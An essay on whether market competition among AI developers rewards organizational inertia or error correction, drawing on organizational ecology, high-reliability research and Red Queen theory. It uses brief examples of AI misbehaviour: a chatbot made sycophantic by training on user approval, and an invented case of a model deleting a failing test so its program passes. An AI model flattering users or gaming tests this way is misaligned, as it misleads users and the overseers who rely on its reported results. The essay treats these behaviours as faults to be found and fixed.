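# Whether competition among AI developers rewards inertia or error correction

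## What selection, inertia and error correction mean for AI labs

Organizational ecology, a branch of sociology, studies how populations of organizations, such as a country's breweries or newspapers, grow, change and die out. Many of its researchers have argued that competition tends to eliminate organizations that change their basic structure and keep those that don't. They based this argument on older and slower industries than artificial intelligence.

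Competition among AI developers could reward either inertia or error correction. Developers replace their products often, and some of their mistakes, such as a model that misleads its users or a test that fails to detect a dangerous ability, are expensive to repair. A company that stops to repair such a mistake may lose ground to a rival that carries on, or it may gain ground if buyers prefer a product that works. The question matters most for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

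### Adaptation and selection

Suppose nearly every surviving firm in an industry has a large legal department. The firms may have hired lawyers because they saw lawsuits becoming more common, or the firms without lawyers may have gone bankrupt. The first explanation is adaptation, in which organizations change themselves to suit their circumstances. The second is selection, in which some organizations, practices or products survive, grow or find imitators while others shrink or disappear. Selection can occur without any single firm changing. Either process could produce the same survivors, so a survey of those survivors cannot distinguish between them.

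Most writers on organizations favoured explanations based on adaptation when the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed selection as an alternative in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977). They accepted that managers look out for threats and respond to them, but doubted that the response could go very far. Machinery and specialized staff are hard to move to new tasks, and leaders know less than they need to about their own organizations. Agreed procedures also acquire a moral force, so a research university short of students will seldom consider giving up teaching. Finally, a reorganization takes resources from some units immediately, while its benefits are general and come later, so the units that lose resources have good reason to resist. This last obstacle applies in much the same way to correcting mistakes.

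Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, summarize the classical doctrine that organizations face strong pressure to stay as they were founded, and that populations change largely because new organizations appear and old ones dissolve. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, call the manager's role "inactive" under this selection account and "reactive" under the alternative, in which organizations adapt. If labs adapt, a chief executive's decision to delay a risky model can reshape the lab, whereas on the selection account the outcome depends on whether labs with that sort of chief executive survive.

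Selection works in three steps, which the sociologist Howard Aldrich traces to Donald Campbell, according to Dobbin's (2001) review of Aldrich's book *Organizations Evolving*. Variation introduces new routines or new kinds of organization, by accident or by design. Selection then eliminates some of them, and retention preserves the rest. Aldrich also lists a fourth process, struggle, in which people fight for their own routines and firms. In AI, variation might mean that several labs test new models in different ways. If the labs with one method of testing win more business, keep the method and attract imitators, the method spreads. If each new head of research throws out the old tests, the method is not retained, and the lab's success does not help it spread.

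### Reliability, accountability and the core

Hannan and Freeman (1984) gave the usual explanation for why organizations that do not change might survive competition. They argued that customers and investors value reliability and accountability, and that both depend on stable structures. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) sets out the terms clearly.

Reliability means delivering a product on time and with little variation in quality. Kelly and Amburgey's example is Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed a seat to every passenger on its shuttle service. In June 1961 the airline sent out an extra aircraft for one person who did not fit on the scheduled flight, and the publicity more than repaid the loss. For an AI lab, reliability might mean that a bank whose software uses a model gets answers of the same standard and in the same format next month. A more capable model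 that breaks the bank's software is less reliable from the bank's point of view. A model that gives the same bad advice every day is still reliable in this sense, because reliability depends on how much the answers vary rather than how good they are.

Accountability is the ability to document how an organization made its decisions and to give reasons for them. Demand for it rises with the risk of the product. Kelly and Amburgey point out, for example, that a hospital may need to show that its doctors followed accepted procedure more than it needs every patient to recover. A lab is accountable if, after an accident, it can produce the test results, the name of the person who approved the release and the rule that person applied. Many such rules belong in a safety framework, in which a lab publishes which model capabilities require which safeguards and which require a halt. A lab can still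 be accountable in this sense when it makes a bad decision, as long as it documents the decision and its reasons.

The core features of an organization are harder to change than the rest. They are its mission, authority structure, basic technology and marketing strategy. In an AI lab, these might be a founding promise to develop AI for the public good, who has the authority to stop a release, the training of very large neural networks, and the choice between selling to consumers and selling to businesses. An organization can change its other features without putting its identity in doubt. Kelly and Amburgey list joint ventures, shared directors and some mergers. For a lab, the list might also include its price plans and the look of its app.

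Structural inertia is an organization's resistance to changing its core features, relative to how fast its environment changes. A car maker that takes two years to reorganize its safety testing may be keeping up with its industry, but an AI lab that takes as long is highly inert because new models arrive every few months.

### Three kinds of correction

Error correction means finding a mistake, admitting it and repairing its cause. It takes resources now, while the benefit comes later or goes to others. The resources needed vary greatly depending on what has to be changed. For example, a lab's chatbot might become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them even when this makes it less accurate or harms their interests.

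If a lab's model flatters users, its engineers can tell it not to by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words. That takes hours or days. But the flattery may come from reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries actions and those that score well become more likely. If the scores came from users' approval, the patch hides the error without correcting it, and the next model will probably flatter users too because the cause remains.

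The lab can also withdraw the model and bring back the previous one. If the staff had noticed the problem sooner, they could have halted the training run or held back the finished model. Now the lab loses sales, its computers sit idle, and its rivals use the lost time. Withdrawing the model doesn't change the lab's structure, but it may make the lab less reliable, because customers who built on that model must adjust their own products.

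Alternatively, the lab can change how it works. It might stop using approval as a training signal, or let its testers block a launch over the objections of the people who sell the product. The ecologists' warning applies most directly to changes like these, which can alter the lab's basic technology or authority structure. It applies much less to a patch. A withdrawal falls in between, and on their account its danger depends on how much customers mind the interruption.

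A single incident may require all of these repairs, but a lab under pressure will be tempted to make only the easiest one.

An inert lab can still correct its errors. A lab might adopt a rule at its founding that any failed safety test stops a launch until somebody has found the cause. Over five years the rule could stop twenty launches while the lab's mission, chain of command, technology and market all stayed the same. An organizational ecologist would call that lab inert, even though it regularly corrected errors. Another lab could replace its leaders and reorganize its departments every year and still carry the same fault from one model to the next. So proof that structural change is dangerous would apply only to corrections that require structural change.

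The fixed routine catches only the errors that its designers thought of. If its tests measure the wrong thing, the lab must repair the routine itself, which people will have good reason to leave alone after years of apparent success.

### What selection acts on

"Selection" is ambiguous unless we say what survives or disappears. Hannan and Freeman noted that the same event can look like selection at one level and adaptation at the level above. For example, when a lab's managers drop one team's way of testing models and spread another's, the practices undergo selection and the lab adapts. In AI, selection could act on at least three things: labs, practices and series of models.

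*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence (2026)* takes the labs as its "organisms", which compete for capital, computing power, talent and data. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, looks inside the firm as well and compares its routines to genes. The comparison is loose, since organizations also learn rules and know-how from one another, so a routine can outlive the firm that invented it. Harré uses an equation due to the geneticist George Price to keep the levels apart. Applied to labs and their teams, it reads:

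average growth × change in the average trait = covariance of growth and trait between labs + average covariance of growth and trait within labs

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Careful teams, meaning those that trace errors to their causes, can become a smaller share of all staff even when the market rewards labs that have more of them. Suppose two labs each have four teams of equal size, with three careful teams in lab A and one in lab B, and managers in both labs favour the careless teams. In lab A the careful teams grow by 20% and the careless one by 60%. In lab B the careful team shrinks by 20% and the careless ones grow by 20%. Lab A therefore grows by 30% and lab B by only 10%, so competition between the labs favours correction, but careful teams' share of all staff falls from 50% to about 46%.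 In the equation, the term between labs is +0.025 and the term within labs is −0.075. Their sum, divided by the average growth factor of 1.2, gives a fall of about 0.042.

A model lineage is a series of models linked by shared weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data, training methods or outputs used to train successors. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence (2026)* matches the steps of evolution to ordinary engineering. Inheritance happens when developers start from an earlier model's weights or reuse its data, and variation happens when they mix the data differently or set a new training objective. Selection happens because scores on standard tests influence deployment and funding, and widely used models leave more descendants. Whether later models inherit errors along with abilities is a separate empirical question.

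Researchers still disagree about how far such processes amount to evolution. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market (2026)* describes a small demonstration in which AI agents answered arithmetic problems for a simulated market and new agents received altered copies of successful agents' system prompts. The population developed undesirable traits that no incentive had directly rewarded. Because a trait can also spread just through the way copies vary, the experiment included a version with copying and alteration but no incentives. Nobody can run that comparison on the AI industry, so when several labs take up the same habit, it may have spread because it helped them or just because it was easy to pick up.

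### How selection reaches a lab

Closure is the bluntest form of selection and the one organizational ecologists usually count. They measure it with a failure rate, the chance per unit of time that a surviving organization closes or is absorbed. Kelly and Amburgey also count a firm as failed if a new owner merges it into other operations. This definition suits airlines better than software companies, whose founders may have hoped to sell from the start.

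Most pressure on a lab falls well short of forcing it to close. Customers switch to another model, often knowing nothing of the practices that produced it. Investors decide which labs can afford the next training run, based on bets about future growth. Skilled researchers leave, which weakens one lab and carries its methods to another. Governments buy from labs, license them, fine them and forbid some of their activities. Labs can also imitate one another, which can spread a practice through the industry without any lab growing or shrinking. Finally, labs face what Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, calls diffuse competition, which arises whenever organizations depend on the same limited resources, even if they cooperate. For example, two labs that share safety research still need the same chips and the same few hundred specialists.

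These groups notice different mistakes. A customer sees a wrong answer but may never learn that the model helped a fraudster rob someone else. An unpriced error is a mistake that doesn't affect the sales or funding of whoever made it, because the harm falls on outsiders or comes too late. Customers and investors give a lab little reason to fix such errors.

Frontier labs are hard to study with organizational ecologists' methods because there are few of them and few have closed. Carroll writes that these studies usually go back to the beginning of an industry and follow every organization that enters or leaves it. For American car makers from 1885 to 1981, that meant 2,149 producers, as well as more than 3,000 attempts that never reached production. Leaving out firms that made fewer than ten cars a year would have excluded Buick, Olds and Packard in their early days. A study of only frontier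 labs has a similar flaw, because a company counts as a frontier lab only after it has succeeded.

Selection may also apply less to large AI developers than to small ones. Astley and Van de Ven report that organizational ecologists themselves thought selection described small, powerless organizations much better than large, politically well-connected ones, which seldom shut down. Turnover among the biggest corporations had fallen markedly over the twentieth century. A large firm can also move money from a failing line of business to a better one, or use advertising revenue to support an AI division through a bad year.

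Market share and funding therefore often serve as proxies for survival in arguments about AI labs. They are usable proxies, but they change faster than failure rates and measure something different. A lab that halts a model may lose customers for a quarter without becoming more likely to close. A lab can also receive funding for years before anyone finds out whether its mistakes were serious.

There are three views on what selection favours when a lab finds a costly mistake. The first is that it favours inertia. *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) states as a theorem that median inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations. The second is that selection favours error correction, because labs that repair the causes of their mistakes end up with better products and more trust than labs that do not. The third is that it favours speed, so labs quickly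 repair the errors that cost them sales or funding and leave the rest alone.

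## The case that selection favours inert organizations

Hannan and Freeman's 1984 argument for inertia begins with an organization's customers and funders. A team of skilled workers assembled for one job can often do it as well and as cheaply as a permanent firm, but a customer who will need the same thing next year can't count on that team still existing. Hannan and Freeman therefore expect customers to pay extra for reliability, and also for accountability if they might face a lawsuit or an audit. Organizations with both qualities should survive longer than others.

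### From reliable products to inert survivors

Reliability and accountability both depend on repetition. A hospital gives steady care because its nurses, pharmacists and surgeons divide the work the same way each day. It can justify a decision because the same person signs the same form each time. Hannan and Freeman called a structure reproducible if an organization can recreate it day after day. Kelly and Amburgey explain that organizations achieve this by writing down their goals and standardizing their routines.

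The habits that make a structure easy to repeat also make it hard to change. A pharmacist who has followed one procedure for ten years would be slower and less accurate with a new one. So if selection keeps organizations with reproducible structures, it also keeps organizations that resist change, even if no customer or investor wanted inertia for its own sake.

Hannan and Freeman's 1977 paper assumed strong inertia, which invited the reply that plenty of organizations are flexible. Hannan describes their 1984 paper as instead deriving inertia "as a theorem in an evolutionary argument". A population can begin with many flexible organizations and still end up mostly inert, because the flexible ones close sooner on average, even if their managers want to change and know how. Hannan and Freeman also expected older organizations to be more inert than young ones, since their routines have had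 more time to settle.

Hannan and Freeman explained why flexible organizations close sooner using what sociologists call the liability of newness, the tendency of young organizations to fail more often than old ones. Staff at a young organization are still learning their jobs, and the organization has few established relationships with suppliers or customers. Hannan and Freeman argued that reorganizing core features brings these conditions back. Suppose a firm's failure rate was 15% a year when it opened and is 4% after twenty years. If it replaces its technology and chain of command, the staff must learn new jobs and customers can no longer judge the firm by its record, so the failure rate climbs back towards 15%. If the firm survives, the rate falls again as the new routines settle.

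On this account, changing an organization's structure is dangerous in itself, even if the new structure would work better once everybody had learned it. However, a firm in its second year already has a failure rate near 15%, so returning to a new firm's risk of failure adds little danger. Some frontier labs are only a few years old, so this part of the case is weaker for them.

### How one change makes others necessary

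Hannan and Freeman assumed that an organization's failure rate keeps rising while it reorganizes. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), derived this from a model in which one change requires others. In the model, an organization is a set of units, some of which set rules for others. When one unit changes its rules, the practices of the units below it may break the new rules. Each of those units then adjusts, which may leave more units out of compliance. The cascade ends when every unit complies again.

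Suppose a lab gives its safety office a veto over launches. The office now sets rules for the training team and for the product team. The training team also sets rules for the product team, because the product has to fit the model. Suppose that whenever one of these units changes, each team that must follow its rules has a 50% chance of ending up in breach. The expected number of breaches is then:

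0.5 (training team) + 0.5 (product team, directly) + 0.5 × 0.5 (product team, through the training team) = 1.25

Hannan and colleagues call this number the centrality of the unit where the change began. Multiplying it by the average time a unit takes to adjust gives the expected total time that units spend reorganizing. If a team takes four months on average, the expected total for the veto is 5 team-months. It would be 4 if the training team set no rules for the product team. Averaging centrality over all the units gives the organization's intricacy, which predicts how much reorganizing a change will cause when nobody knows where it will start.

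In this model, reorganizing harms an organization by distracting people from the work that brings in money. A unit that is busy reorganizing misses more opportunities, so the organization's resources grow more slowly and it is less able to survive a bad year. Before Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, Hewlett-Packard's chief executive told the units involved to "keep the plane flying", an allusion to early pilots who crashed because they were absorbed in a cockpit warning.

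General Motors does not fit the model easily. In 1920 the company adopted a plan to decentralize. Alfred Sloan, who later ran it, wrote that nobody could have deduced from the plan which decisions would stay with the divisions. Changes to product policy, coordination and finance followed, yet General Motors came to dominate its industry. Sloan gave some of the credit to the mistakes of competitors such as Ford, and Hannan and colleagues think it plausible that the main rivals in that fast-growing market were all suffering from reorganizations of their own. This explanation reconciles the case with the model after the fact, but researchers could test its implication that a reorganization should do less harm when rivals are reorganizing at the same time.

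The cascade model also changes what counts as a core feature. Hannan and colleagues now consider the fixed list of four core features unfounded and judge a change by how many other changes it sets off. A new safety test is a small change if only the testers use its results, but it may be a large one if the training schedule, the launch date and the wording of customer contracts all depend on the score.

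### Why managers start changes they will regret

Managers would seldom begin a ruinous reorganization if they could foresee its consequences. In an extension of the model, they fail to foresee them because of opacity, which means that they cannot see some of the connections between units.

In the veto example, suppose the safety office doesn't know that the training team sets rules for the product team. It foresees one breach and allows 4 team-months to resolve it. The expected number of breaches is actually 1.25, and the unforeseen ones take longer to resolve because nobody has prepared for them and teams must adjust one after another instead of all at once. If an unforeseen breach takes 8 team-months instead of 4, the expected total is 1 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6 team-months, 50% more than the office planned for.

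People also forget rules that have not applied for a long time. A lab's contracts might promise customers a year's notice before it withdraws a model. If the lab has never withdrawn one at short notice, its staff may rediscover the clause only when the safety office tries to withdraw a model quickly.

Xerox made this kind of miscalculation in 1999, while its profits were rising. It merged 36 billing centres into three while moving 15,000 sales staff from regional teams to teams organized by industry. Billing errors multiplied, and the sales staff spent much of their time sorting them out instead of meeting their new customers. Customers left, and the company's recently appointed chief executive lost the job within 18 months.

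The collapse of Barings Bank bears more directly on error correction. In the early 1990s an internal study found that the bank's securities arm lacked budgets and effective controls, so managers set out to merge it into the rest of the bank. Under the new structure, staff in Asia answered to both a local manager and a manager for their type of product. It was unclear which of them supervised Nicholas Leeson, a trader in Singapore who was also in charge of settling his own trades. Leeson's hidden losses bankrupted the bank in February 1995. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister blamed confusion over reporting lines during the reorganization, among other failings.

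The managers at Barings were trying to repair a real fault, and the repair left a long period in which nobody was clearly responsible. But the case also supports the opposite lesson, because the bank had known for years about the weak controls that destroyed it and had not finished fixing them.

### What happens to the population

Hannan and colleagues then asked how such reorganizations affect a whole population. Their main theorem, that median inertia rises over time, applies to a closed population, one that no newcomers join. For example, if a hundred firms are founded in the same year and the most flexible ones close soonest, the median inertia of the remaining firms rises even though no firm has changed its character.

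According to their other theorems, selection favours inertia more strongly when organizations are more intricate and more opaque. Opacity has this effect because managers with poor foresight make changes that do more harm than good, so reluctance to change protects an organization from its managers' mistakes. Selection for inertia is weaker when an organization's culture forbids more of the structures that its official rules allow. This result is surprising, since cultural opposition also prolongs each reorganization.

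The theorem gives the direction of change but not its speed. It also fits the AI industry imperfectly, because people keep founding new labs. If enough of these labs are flexible, median inertia may not rise at all.

### A numerical example

Small differences in failure rates can produce a good deal of selection. Suppose an industry starts with 1,000 inert firms and 1,000 firms that reorganize to correct their errors. The inert firms fail at a constant rate of 0.10 a year. The others fail at 0.15 on average, counting both the dangerous periods of reorganization and the calmer ones between. With a constant rate, the fraction of firms still alive after a given time is *e* raised to minus the rate multiplied by the number of years. After ten years that leaves:

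- inert firms: 1,000 × e^(−1.0) ≈ 368
- reorganizing firms: 1,000 × e^(−1.5) ≈ 223

Inert firms are now about 62% of the survivors, up from half.

So far, errors have not affected the inert firms' failure rate. Suppose instead that uncorrected errors accumulate and raise that rate by 0.02 each year, from 0.10 to 0.30 over the decade. The average rate is then 0.20, 135 inert firms survive, and their share falls to about 38%. If errors add 0.01 a year, the two groups end up the same size, because the inert firms' rate then averages 0.15, the same as the other group's.

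| Added to the inert firms' failure rate each year | Inert share after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 56% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 51% | 50% | 38% |

The bottom row shows that inert firms hold a small lead at first even when their errors will eventually ruin them, so the time horizon matters. The break-even figure is twice the gap between the two starting rates, divided by the number of years. Over ten years that is 2 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.01, but over two years it is 0.05. If a race among labs were decided within two years, errors would have to become dangerous to their makers five times as fast as in a ten-year race before correcting them gave a lab an advantage.

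These rates are invented, and the example assumes that reorganizing firms fix all their errors while inert firms fix none. Estimating such rates from real firms is also difficult, because an industry's failure rate can fall without any firm becoming safer. In the version without errors, it falls from 0.125 to about 0.119 over the decade because the frailer firms close. *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations* traces research on such mixed populations through studies of labour turnover and human mortality. The same sorting might explain part of the liability of newness. If old firms fail less often only because the weak ones have already closed, age has not protected the survivors, and they would not lose any protection by reorganizing.

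### The argument applied to a frontier lab

The case for inertia is strongest when a correction changes how a lab trains its models. Suppose the lab whose models flatter users because training rewards approval stops using approval as a reward. The data team must find another signal. Testers must recalibrate their tests, whose pass marks were set for the old models. The product team must rewrite system prompts fitted to the previous model's habits, and business customers must recheck the software they have built on the lab's models. Much of this work cannot start until another team has finished.

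Rivals meanwhile release new models every few months. In the cascade model, the number of extra opportunities a lab misses is the product of three things: how often opportunities reach each team, how much more likely a team is to miss one while reorganizing, and the total time teams spend reorganizing. If two opportunities a month reach each team and a reorganizing team misses an additional 30% of them, the lab misses 3.6 extra opportunities over the 6 team-months in the earlier example. In an industry that moved at a quarter of the speed, it would miss 0.9. One of the missed opportunities might be the investment that would have paid for the next training run.

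A lab's managers may also have worse foresight than managers elsewhere, because engineers can't predict all the effects of a change in training. Training a model to flatter less, for example, could affect how it writes code or responds to dangerous requests. Each unexpected effect creates unplanned work for some team. Hannan and colleagues wrote about connections between organizational units and did not consider neural networks, but extending their argument to neural networks seems reasonable.

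The lab also becomes less accountable for a while. If a hospital asks for evidence that the new model is safe, most of the lab's test records are for models trained by a method it has abandoned. A competitor that kept its training method can provide years of comparable results, though some come from tests that failed to detect flattery.

That competitor delivers on schedule, and its customers get the behaviour they are used to. Its engineers may also know about the flattery. The competitor gains customers and then capital, and smaller labs copy its methods. After several rounds, most leading labs would be ones that had left their training alone, even if nobody at any of them had decided that flattering users was acceptable.

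The weakest premise in this argument is that buyers value reliability. Customers who switch every few months to the most capable model are not rewarding reliability in Hannan and Freeman's sense, and they may be so used to rechecking their software that one more interruption hardly matters. The premise is more plausible for banks, hospitals and government departments, which find switching expensive and often have to explain their choice of supplier. The General Motors case suggests another weakness. If several labs found and repaired the same fault in the same months, none would lose much ground to the others.

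### The charge of circularity

A critic could object that the argument is circular. If we call organizations inert because they survived, then "inert organizations survive" is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. Critics of Darwin have made the same complaint about "the survival of the fittest", when "fittest" means only "those that survive".

The reply is that researchers can measure inertia without looking at survival. They can record how often each firm changes its core features, which of its units set rules for which others, and how long a unit takes to adjust, and then wait to see which firms close. These measurements don't guarantee that the firms that change will fail more often, so statistical studies of failure rates can test the claim. The premises of the 1984 argument could also be false. For example, buyers might care more about quality than about steadiness,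 or a firm might deliver steady quality while constantly changing its structure.

This answers the objection as stated, but the circularity can return when researchers decide which features are core. If a firm replaces its technology and prospers, a defender of the theory can say that technology was never core to that firm. Hannan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have treated a very wide variety of features as core. Their own definition, based on cascades, avoids the problem only if researchers map the connections between units before they know whether the firm survived. They point out that the typical study records a single type of change and does not follow the further changes it sets off.

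Their choice of logic also makes the theory harder to refute. They state its claims as rules with exceptions. When individual cases contradict a rule, they keep it and add more specific rules for those cases. They accept that serious enough doubts would justify discarding a rule, and they say that showing one to be false is difficult but not impossible. This may be sensible while a theory is still being developed, but it means that one lab that rebuilt its training methods and flourished would be only weak evidence against the theory.

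The Nature Institute's *Dogma and Doubt*, an essay on the tautology charge in biology, argues that the real difficulty is inconclusive evidence. People who find an argument convincing before anyone has tested it may keep believing it when the tests are inconclusive. The argument for inertia carries the same risk, because it is easy to follow and most people can think of a reorganization that went badly. To guard against this, researchers would have to decide in advance which changes count as core, then compare organizations that made them with similar ones that did not. If the organizations that rebuilt their core routines survived at least as long as the others, that would count against the theory.

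## The case that selection favours organizations that correct their errors

Hannan and Freeman assumed that steady results come from steady routines. But some organizations seem to get steady results by constantly looking for small faults and adjusting to them. If that is how reliability works, customers who pay for it are paying for error correction, and selection should favour the organizations that do it well. Some organizational ecologists reach a similar conclusion by arguing that competition forces firms to learn. So does the AI developer Anthropic, which claims that a careful lab can prosper and push its competitors to copy it.

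### Reliability through constant adjustment

Researchers call an organization highly reliable if it runs a hazardous operation for years with very few serious accidents. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* traces the study of these organizations to a group at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. The group studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the control of a power grid, all operations in which a small slip can have terrible results.

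Karl Weick, who joined the group early on, later tried to explain what people in such places do differently. In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld identified five habits that together produce "collective mindfulness", an alertness to detail combined with the ability to act on it.

An invented case from an AI lab shows how the habits fit together. A tester notices that a model, when asked to repair a program, has twice deleted the test that the program was failing. The finished programs run, so a busy team might ignore the deletions. A mindful team treats them as evidence about the health of the whole system, which Weick and colleagues call preoccupation with failure. The team distrusts the first easy explanation, such as a glitch in the testing software, and asks people with a different background to look. The engineers running the training share an up-to-date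 picture of what the model is doing, so they hear about the deletions the same day. They have also kept earlier copies of the model in case of unforeseen problems. The tester, who knows the most about the fault, can have the run paused without a vice-president's approval. Researchers had seen authority move in this way on aircraft carrier decks as the pace of operations changed.

Weick called reliability "a dynamic non-event", because nothing goes wrong as long as operators keep making small adjustments. The psychologist James Reason contrasts this with the usual view among managers, who blame unreliability on unwanted variation and try to make people behave more consistently. In an ordinary efficient organization, activities stay the same while people understand the situation differently, and those differences tend to show up just before or after an accident. People in a highly reliable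 organization vary their activities with circumstances but keep the same way of noticing trouble and making sense of it.

Hannan and Freeman could accept much of this. Some part of what an organization does still has to be reproducible from day to day, but that part can be the search for errors instead of the work itself.

Finding errors depends on people admitting them. Weick and colleagues describe a sailor who was commended for reporting a tool lost on a carrier, although all the aircraft had to be grounded, and an engineer who received champagne after owning up to a costly error. They also cite a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, which found that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. This complicates comparisons of AI labs, since a lab that discloses many incidents may just be better at finding them. If customers took the number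 as a sign of carelessness, competition would hurt the labs that are best at detecting incidents.

Organizations may be able to teach constant vigilance to new staff and keep it up for years by building it into routines. Frigotto and Zamarian (2015), in *Mindful by routine*, studied the crews of Italian Air Force Tornado jets and argued that routines can direct this kind of attention instead of dulling it. For example, a rule that crews discuss what went wrong after every flight sets when they will look for errors without determining what they will find. Toyota's rule that assembly workers may stop the production line has a similar effect.

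A lab founded with such habits can correct many errors without changing its core features, but an established lab might have to change its authority structure to adopt them. The research is therefore more encouraging for people founding a lab than for people trying to reform one.

### Doubts about high-reliability organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in some technologies, whatever the habits of the staff. Their parts interact in ways nobody can fully follow, and depend on one another so closely that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Weick and colleagues replied that mindfulness changes both conditions, since alert people understand more of the complexity and can interrupt the process. Their reply seems plausible for a training run, which engineers can pause, but less so for a model already running in thousands of companies' software.

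*High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on this dispute, raises the possibility that the whole ideal is "more chimera than reality". The doubt has some basis, because researchers began with organizations already known for having few accidents and then described their habits. An organization with the same habits and a worse record would have been left out, so the early studies cannot show how much the habits helped.

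Leveson, Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow's followers and the high-reliability researchers have both failed to separate reliability from safety. Looking hard for failures helps only if people have a sound idea of what counts as a failure. For example, a lab could find and fix every case in which its model fails to follow instructions, and end up with a model that follows a criminal's instructions too.

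The main weakness of this research as evidence about selection is that few of these organizations faced much competition. Navies don't compete for customers, air traffic control is usually a monopoly, and electricity companies have often been able to recover the cost of precautions through regulated prices. So the research is good evidence that people can build error correction into an organization's daily work, but it doesn't show whether such an organization would survive against cheaper or faster rivals.

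### Red Queen competition

Barnett and Hansen (1996), in *The Red Queen in organizational evolution*, describe how competing firms push one another to improve. A firm that faces competition looks for ways to perform better. If it finds one, it becomes a stronger competitor, so its rivals have to search as well, and their improvements send the first firm back to searching. All of them get better, though none may gain ground on the others. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. Biologists had already borrowed it for species that keep evolving in response to one another.

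On this account competition does more than remove weak firms. It also trains those that remain, and a firm without rivals misses the training.

Barnett and Hansen tested the idea on the failure rates of banks in Illinois, where thousands of retail banks operated at some time between 1900 and 1993. State law restricted branches for most of that period, so a typical bank competed with a few others in its own town, and its history of competition differed from that of a bank in the next county. They separated the competition each bank had faced recently from what it had faced in the more distant past.

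As Barnett and Hansen had predicted, recent experience of competition made a bank less likely to fail, while experience from long ago made it more likely to. They attribute the second effect to a competency trap, in which an organization becomes so good at an old way of working that it keeps using it after conditions have changed. Suppose two banks each have three rivals today. One has competed with them for the past five years. The other competed with three rivals decades ago, then had none until this year. The second bank's lessons about competition concern customers and rivals that no longer exist.

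Barnett and Hansen also predicted harm to organizations whose rivals came from many different cohorts (groups of firms founded at about the same time), and the Illinois data supported this too. Each cohort may require a different response, and what a firm learns from competing with one can get in the way of dealing with the next.

Frontier labs have the helpful kind of experience, since nearly all their competition is recent. But they compete with several kinds of rivals, including advertising companies with enormous revenues, start-ups that sell coding tools, and Chinese labs that give their models away. If labs are like the banks, what they learn from competing with one kind of rival may not prepare them well for the others.

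The results may have arisen because weak banks closed, not because rivalry made any bank better at correcting mistakes. A related finding about makers of hard disk drives has the same problem. Large manufacturers tended to do well in contests over new technology but to become weaker competitors over time than small ones. Their size may have spared them the pressure to improve, or it may have kept unfit firms alive. Either explanation could apply to an AI division that a profitable parent company supports.

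Red Queen competition also leads firms to look only for errors that hurt them against their rivals. A bank that loses depositors because its clerks are slow will train its clerks, but it won't learn from its rivals that its loans are ruining borrowers in another state. AI labs would likewise miss errors that harm others without hurting their own business.

*The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia* (Barnett and Pontikes, 2008) uses the theory to explain why successful organizations so often move in a new direction and then fail. Surviving competition adapts a firm closely to its own market, which makes entering a different one more dangerous. Meanwhile, its managers conclude from their past victories that they are good at change. The managers most inclined to enter a new market are therefore running the firms for which it is most dangerous. Barnett and Pontikes found support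 for this among computer makers, where successful firms had many chances to move into new kinds of machine.

The Red Queen researchers agree with Hannan and Freeman that major change is dangerous. They differ mainly over improvement within a familiar line of business, where rivalry seems to help. Most corrections to an AI model are improvements of that sort. Replacing the method used to train it is harder to classify, because the market stays the same while much of what the engineers have learned loses its value. Managers who have had a string of successful models might also underestimate the difficulty of replacing the method.

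### The race to the top

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that competition can spread careful practices much as it spread better banking. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists starting a "race to the top" among the company's values, meaning that developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. The company calls this a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees".

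*Inside Anthropic*, a summary of the co-founders' views, argues that safety research improves the product because customers don't want a model that makes things up or that a user can easily talk out of its safeguards. Anthropic also publishes its safety framework, so employees, customers and regulators can ask other labs for the same promises, which gives those labs a reason to match them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that the strategy works only if the careful lab is at the frontier, because rivals have little reason to imitate a company that isn't taking business from them (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's constitution for Claude, a document about the values it wants the model to have, which describes Anthropic's position as a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic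 would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

The race starts only if a safeguard brings in more revenue than it costs. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a new safeguard costs a lab 3% of its revenue and attracts customers worth 5%. Rivals lose those customers and adopt the safeguard to win them back. Every lab then pays the 3%, none has an advantage, and the whole industry is more careful. But if the safeguard attracts customers worth only 1%, the first lab is 2% worse off for as long as it keeps the safeguard, and its rivals have no commercial reason to copy it. The safeguard could still spread through embarrassment, staff who insist on it, or a law.

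Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that did spread. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Anthropic's account. However, the British government was pressing the leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the other companies might have written something similar anyway. A California law that Anthropic endorsed, SB 53, has since made such documents compulsory for large developers.

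Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is a less clear example. Anthropic invested in it early and other labs later expanded their own work, but the practice spread at least partly because people changed jobs. Chris Olah had led interpretability research at OpenAI before leaving to co-found Anthropic.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

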